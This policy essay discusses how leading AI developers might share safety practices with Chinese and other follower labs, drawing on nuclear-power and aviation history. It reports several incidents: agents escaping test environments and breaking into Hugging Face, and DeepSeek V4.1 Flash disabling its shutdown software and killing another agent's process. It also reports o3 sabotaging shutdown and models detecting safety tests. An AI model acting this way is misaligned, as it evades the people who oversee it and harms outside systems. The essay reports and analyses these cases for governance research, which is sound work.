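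Chinese companies publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published results for only 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the 31 models had a result available by the time of release. The companies may have run tests privately, and Chinese developers often release many small versions of one model, which lowers the percentage. The figure would be more informative alongside a comparable one for American companies. Even CAICT names few of the models it criticises in its safety tests, much as WANO keeps its grades from the public.

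Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which describes what visitors heard at a large AI conference in Shanghai, similarly says that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of obeying regulations rather than as a research goal. Several people there blamed American limits on chip sales, which they said left companies with less computing power for testing. They have an interest in ending those limits, but a developer short of chips could well cut testing before it cuts training.

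Z.ai and DeepSeek have both taken public steps on safety since the institute gathered its evidence. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at hacking (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The institute had criticised Z.ai for having no published safety framework. In November, Z.ai staff and the Beijing-based group Concordia AI published one for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which lists three contributors from Z.ai. DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) on terms that gave DeepSeek no power to revise or block the findings. Z.ai's delay was short and the framework is only a document, but neither company had done anything comparable in public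 a year earlier.

### Failures at the frontier

The most serious known incidents of 2026 involved the leaders. In July, OpenAI's agents were being tested on their hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the agents had escaped from the test environment, ExploitGym.

OpenAI disclosed that models had also gone beyond the permitted scope 19 times in a UK AISI test that began on 25 July. Two of the cases involved its own GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta had also reported escapes from test environments. Kimi K3 also escaped one in a test by the American firm Frontier Security, but it did not try to attack anyone outside.

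This resembles the early history of nuclear power, when pioneers had most of the core melts because they were the first to build and run new kinds of reactor. Agents can escape from a test and break into another company's systems only if they are good enough at hacking, and the leaders had the most capable agents first. Kimi K3 had weaker results in the British and American tests, so it is plausible that followers' models could not yet have escaped and broken into another company's systems.

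The leaders may also have had more incidents because they run more agents, just as the nuclear pioneers ran more reactors. Nobody outside the companies knows how many hours their agents run, so we can't calculate incidents per agent-hour as we can calculate nuclear incidents per reactor-year.

Differences in disclosure are the other possible explanation, as they are for the large number of known nuclear incidents in the United States. OpenAI has published reports on its own failures, and it learned of the 19 cases from a government institute that could have made them public. A foreign security firm revealed Kimi K3's escape. It is not clear who would have reported it if agents had broken out of a test inside a Chinese company.

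The next few months should provide a better test. If followers are four to eight months behind, their models will reach the level of July's agents between about November 2026 and March 2027. Similar break-ins by those models would suggest that the leaders had only met the problem first. If none are reported, the followers may have learned from Hugging Face to isolate their agents properly, which would be an advantage of coming later, or they may have kept break-ins quiet. Open weights make incidents a little harder to hide, because outsiders can run a published model themselves, but they still can't see what happened to it before release.

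The leaders still worry about followers with good hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that such models would speed up attacks if their weights were public. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

### Accidents in use and loss of control

None of these tests measures how often a model causes harm in ordinary use. Barnett found that minor accidents were a poor guide to an airline's death risk, and nobody has shown that jailbreak scores are a better guide to harm from AI. A useful accident rate would need a count of accidents and a measure of use. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on publicly recorded incidents, which will be most complete for the companies and countries that disclose most. Use is also hard to measure. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion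 tokens, or pieces of text, on one platform in the week after its release in October, but nobody can measure how much people use copies on their own computers.

We have a little evidence about whether followers' models stay under human control. The Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 tests of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash without money or special access from the company, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one about blackmail. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time. That fell to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a long task, it also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

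Models from leading countries can behave this way too. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged its own shutdown, even when told to allow it. The two groups used different tests, so we can't tell from their results whether DeepSeek's model is worse than an American model of the same capability. Running both models through Fangcun's 34 tests would be a cheap first step towards finding out.

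Even then the results might mislead, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes research that found this in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Fangcun saw signs of it in V4.1 Flash. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, but it may also disable a shutdown program that it would leave alone if the shutdown seemed real. We therefore don't know whether 39% is too low or too high.

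## What safety assistance to AI followers could look like

Reactor vendors supply manuals and experienced staff along with the reactor. The nearest equivalents of this support in AI are software for testing models, guidance on using that software, and access to models that run behind filters on the developer's own computers.

### Tools, guidance and hosted models

Much of the testing software is free. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions a joint testing trial in which national AI institutes used two free packages, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot. In July 2026 the institutes' international network finished its first guide to good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Anyone, including a Chinese developer,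 can read the guide, which explains how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, draw out a model's best performance and log what happened.

Tests for the most dangerous skills are harder to get. The Canadian institute favours openness about methods, but it would withhold biological and hacking test sets and details of jailbreaks, because criminals could use them and models could learn the answers in training. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did worst on these same subjects. Without access to the withheld tests, a follower has to write its own or ask someone else to run them.

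A country with no AI developer of its own can rent a leading model, which comes with the developer's filters and monitoring. This is the fullest form of vendor support, but it doesn't cover models the country trains itself, and the vendor's government can end it, as Canada did at the Karachi nuclear plant. Users of open-weight models get much less support. A developer that publishes weights usually doesn't know who is running them, so it can't warn those users of a fault directly, as Boeing can warn the airlines that fly its aircraft.

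### Staff exchange and joint research

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American AI safety research has no foreign co-authors. Joint papers spread ideas, but readers learn little from them about how a company decides to delay a release when its safety staff object.

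Working side by side would teach more, but it also passes on other skills. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998. Its first head later founded a Chinese AI company, and in 2015 a team at the laboratory published residual networks, a design that made much deeper neural networks practical. The laboratory benefited both countries, mostly by advancing their AI capabilities.

A leading developer is unlikely to let a Chinese engineer work with the people training its next model. It could more easily bring a French or Korean engineer into the team that builds its filters, or lend its own staff to a follower's national institute. The institutes mostly meet, compare methods and write guidance, which is a poor substitute for spending six months working in another team.

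### Joint testing and peer review

| Group | Members | What they do together |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United States | Compare testing methods, run joint tests |
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Exchange jailbreaks, threats and findings on dangerous capabilities |
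| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Promise independent audits and internal controls |

No Chinese company or institute belongs to any of these groups. The network does include some followers, such as France, the home of Mistral.

The network dates from November 2024. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members do not treat it as neutral. NIST (2026) announced that the American institute, CAISI, would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there as well as for better measurement.

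Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum's list of announcements shows no later member. Under a March 2025 agreement, members tell one another about weaknesses in their models, according to *FMF Information Sharing*. The forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A follower could use both, but the forum also helps its members guard against followers. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use it to share information about rivals that copy their models through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers.

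In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. The tests fell short of a WANO review because they examined the models but not how each company made decisions. A fuller review would cover who can stop a release and what happened the last time someone tried.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning something stricter, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are modelling it on FINRA, the body that American stockbrokers must join and that can fine or expel them. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. FINRA, by contrast, answers to a federal regulator. American nuclear operators also needed a federal regulator, since years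 of criticism from their own institute had not changed practices at the Peach Bottom plant before the government shut it down.

### Do AI companies share a reputation?

Ding and Li's account of WANO depends on one operator's accident harming all the others. If that isn't true in AI, leading developers have little commercial reason to help the weakest.

The aftermath of July's break-in at Hugging Face suggests that AI companies to some extent expect one developer's failure to bring rules for all of them. By mid-September, OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*), and calls for stricter regulation were growing. On 29 September six companies signed the White House accord, although only OpenAI's agents had carried out the break-in (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).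 But the timing is weak evidence, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information through the forum and may have had other reasons to sign.

An accident may still win customers for a developer's competitors, because a business that loses confidence in one model can often switch to another within days. A foreign competitor is even more likely to gain. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and gave them as a reason for American companies to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not distinguish between Chinese developers, so Z.ai could well suffer for a failure at DeepSeek, while an American company might win customers from both.

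A reputation collective therefore looks more plausible among the developers of one country than between American and Chinese developers. Nuclear operators might have seemed just as divided before 1986. After Chernobyl, Western utilities realized that a Soviet accident could threaten their own plants, and in 1989 they founded WANO with Soviet operators. A bad enough AI accident might have the same effect, but the harm would already have been done.

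### Where rivals could cooperate

Bucknall and his co-authors ask which kinds of technical work rival states could do together without endangering themselves. They consider four risks: joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a state's rival more than the state itself, reveal secrets about other strategic technology, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

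| Area | Example | Main reasons for the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used in training | It checks claims that a party has already made, so it adds little capability. Inspectors might see secret hardware, or a partner might build in a way to cheat. | Easier |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks, a common definition of an incident | They record what all sides already know. States may try to write standards that favour their own companies. | Easier |
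| Infrastructure | Testing software, a shared computing centre | The same tools and chips can serve to build dangerous systems, and a partner could tamper with them. | Harder |
| Evaluation | Joint tests of hacking skills | Methods for drawing out a model's best performance can also improve it. Tests may expose secrets or give partners access to models. | Harder |

The ratings describe whole areas, and the paper finds exceptions in each. Proving mathematically that a system meets its specification counts as verification, but it could reveal properties the developer did not know about. Sharing general testing software such as Inspect, or testing for biased answers, carries little risk, although both belong to areas rated harder. Some of the dangers can also be reduced. If partners develop a verification tool in the open and pay outsiders to look for flaws, someone is more likely to find a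 hidden backdoor. The Open Skies Treaty addressed a similar problem by letting countries photograph one another from the air only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

The ratings are reasoned judgements by 22 authors, all at European or North American institutions. Chinese officials might worry more about inspectors in their data centres than about shared tests. The paper also deliberately does not assess how much good each kind of cooperation would do, and the record of older technologies suggests that the help that is safe to give is often not the help that is useful. Sharing protocols is low-risk because they contain common knowledge, but ICAO's scores show that states adopt written rules much more readily than they enforce them. Verification lets one side check the other's claims but doesn't teach the other side to build a safer model. The hands-on work that helped Korean engineers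 and Chinese aviation officials is most like joint testing, which Bucknall and colleagues consider harder.

### Where the analogy is weak

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is led by private companies, is hard to detect and changes quickly. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful even where it fails, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Much of this literature is about weapons and arms races. Reactors and airliners are closer to AI in some ways, since companies run them every day for paying customers, but at least five differences affect what we can learn from them.

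AI followers do not need a vendor, because a developer can train a model on a competitor's answers. Pakistan had no comparable way to copy a Canadian reactor. The lesson that suppliers can insist on training and standards as part of the sale therefore applies less to AI. Chip makers and cloud companies still have some of that influence. Hatz describes a proposal by O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace", in which states that regulate their most advanced AI would share its benefits and jointly restrict supplies to states that stay outside. But chip makers know little about making a model refuse dangerous requests, so someone else would have to provide the safety help.

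Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can fix or withdraw every copy. Reactors and aircraft can be changed or stopped after they enter service. Engineers added better emergency cooling to Soviet-designed reactors years after they started, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX within months of the first crash. Late assistance with open-weight models therefore helps much less than it did with reactors in Eastern Europe, and most assistance has to arrive before release. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 at least shows that a follower will sometimes leave time for it.

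The third difference is misuse. A reactor operator wants to avoid a meltdown for its own sake, but a developer whose model helps a criminal may never hear of it, and the victims are other people. We should expect developers to want help preventing misuse less than nuclear operators wanted WANO's help. Locks on nuclear weapons are the better precedent. They also guard against misuse, and the United States shared the technology because it benefited from Soviet locks too.

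Safety work can also make a model more capable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers made them both better behaved and more useful. If a shared method halves the harm per use but improves the model enough that people use it three times as much, total harm rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). Hatz also cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety investment can increase risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Canada faced a version of this problem with the refuelling machine at Karachi. Helpers can reduce the problem by choosing methods with little commercial value, such as better incident records, though followers may want these least.

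Finally, AI has no agreed measure of accidents, so nobody can yet tell whether help has worked, the way Barnett could for airlines. Nuclear power also lacked a common scale until 1990, 36 years after a reactor first supplied a grid. The United States and China have agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither country has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A common definition of an incident would be a simple first step, and it falls in an area that Bucknall and colleagues rate as easier.

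### Share widely, share with allies, or deny

One argument for sharing safety methods widely is that a follower's accident or stolen model can hurt people anywhere. Secrecy may also fail. Hatz reports Ord's finding that Soviet spies defeated the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Ord's conclusion that rival AI programmes would stay close behind. The helper also learns about the follower. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials told the South China Morning Post that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. The invented learning curve at the start also favours wide sharing, since the first crude lessons prevented the most accidents.

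Sharing only with allies is roughly what the institutes' network and the Frontier Model Forum do now. Allies can exchange dangerous test sets and jailbreaks that nobody would post online, and they have more of the trust needed for complicated help. But this leaves out the developers of the strongest follower models. It may also leave out much of the world, which Beijing is courting with open-source AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg 2026). In 1946, the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance (Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz). Outsiders may see safety sharing among allies in much the same way if it also protects the allies' lead.

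Supporters of denial want followers to fall further behind, because a longer gap gives defenders more time to use the leading models to find and repair weak software before criminals can download a model as good. By this argument, making a follower's model more attractive is a drawback of helping, even if the help also makes the model safer. The main objections are that a company short of chips may cut its testing first, as people at the Shanghai conference said of Chinese developers, and that a country without foreign help may continue anyway. After Canada withdrew, India went on building reactors by itself, though more slowly than planned, and Pakistan kept its only reactor running.

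The United States is restricting China's access to technology while holding limited talks. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's H200 remains the best chip China can buy under licence, and that Bessent said few had been ordered.

Three days later Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed, by Bessent's account, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In 2024 the two countries had made a narrower promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their governments had also agreed in September to hold regular AI talks and set up the incident channel, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both sides' statements. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay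 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also plans for the talks to cover methods of testing models. AsiaOne's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention any exchange on testing methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Restricting access to chips can be consistent with sharing safety methods if chips mainly affect how capable a model is and the methods mainly affect how it behaves. The two policies conflict when safety testing needs many chips. The United States could license computing time only for safety tests, but it would need a way to confirm that nobody was using that time to train a model, which is one reason to work on verification.

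Much of the disagreement is about what followers would do without help, which was also uncertain at Karachi. If Chinese companies will publish strong models anyway, helping them improve safeguards before release is a gain. But assistance could add to the danger if a shortage of chips and know-how would otherwise prevent those models. The companies have kept publishing strong models despite several years of chip controls, which favours the first view, though nobody knows how good the models would have been without the controls.

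### A package for one mid-sized developer

This example uses an invented country that is friendly with the countries leading in AI. Its only AI company has 300 employees, publishes an open-weight model twice a year, and trails the leaders by eight months. Its national AI institute has 25 technical staff. The costs below are also invented, but they give an idea of scale.

| Help | Cost per year | Closest precedent |
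|---|---|---|
| Eight experienced foreigners for the institute, from at least three countries | $3.2 million | The Emirates' nuclear regulator |
| Four engineers sent abroad and four received, for six months each | $1.0 million | Korean engineers in Connecticut |
| Joint tests before both releases | $1.6 million | American and British tests of Kimi K3 |
| Computing time for the company's own tests | $3.0 million | Western grants for Soviet-designed reactors |
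| A confidential review by staff of other developers | $0.4 million | WANO |
| Total | $9.2 million | |

Before each release, the company would give the finished model to its national institute, which would test it for three weeks with two foreign partners. The partners would run the sensitive biology and hacking tests on their own computers and tell the company the model's scores and the kinds of failure, but not the test questions. The company would then have three weeks for repairs and a second test. After that, it could sell access to the model with filters in place, and publish the weights a month later if no serious problems had appeared.

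The delay would probably cost the company more than $9.2 million. A six-week delay would put its hosted model about nine and a half months behind the leaders instead of eight, and the weights would come out later still. A company whose business depends on being nearly as good as the leaders will resist this, so the institute needs legal power to stop a release. Otherwise the company could ignore the joint tests. The donors should also pay for each release separately and only after the tests, because Western governments lost much of their influence over Soviet-designed reactors once they had paid for the repairs.

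The peer reviewers would examine the company rather than the model. They would interview the staff who run the tests, trace one past warning from the person who raised it to the person who decided how to respond, and report to the chief executive. WANO's four-year cycle would be too slow for a company that replaces its best model every six months, so the reviewers would come every year. Reviewers from competitors could learn trade secrets, which is a reason to choose people from companies with different products and to keep them away from the training code.

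To find out whether the package works, testers need to compare models at the same stage of capability. A leading developer would let the institutes test, without filters, the model it was selling when its capability matched the follower's today. Testers would put the same 500 harmful requests to both models. If the older American model complied with 5% and the follower's with 10%, the difference would be about three standard errors (0.05 ÷ 0.017), too large to attribute to chance. This test is far faster than waiting for reactor-years to accumulate, but it measures refusals rather than accidents.

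For China, the package would have to be much smaller. American companies would not accept secondments, and neither government would hand over its hacking tests. The package could still include the published guide, a common definition of an incident and a staffed alert channel. Each country could also run an agreed set of less sensitive tests on its own models and send the other the results. Neither would have much reason to believe the other's results until it could check that the tested model was the one the company released.
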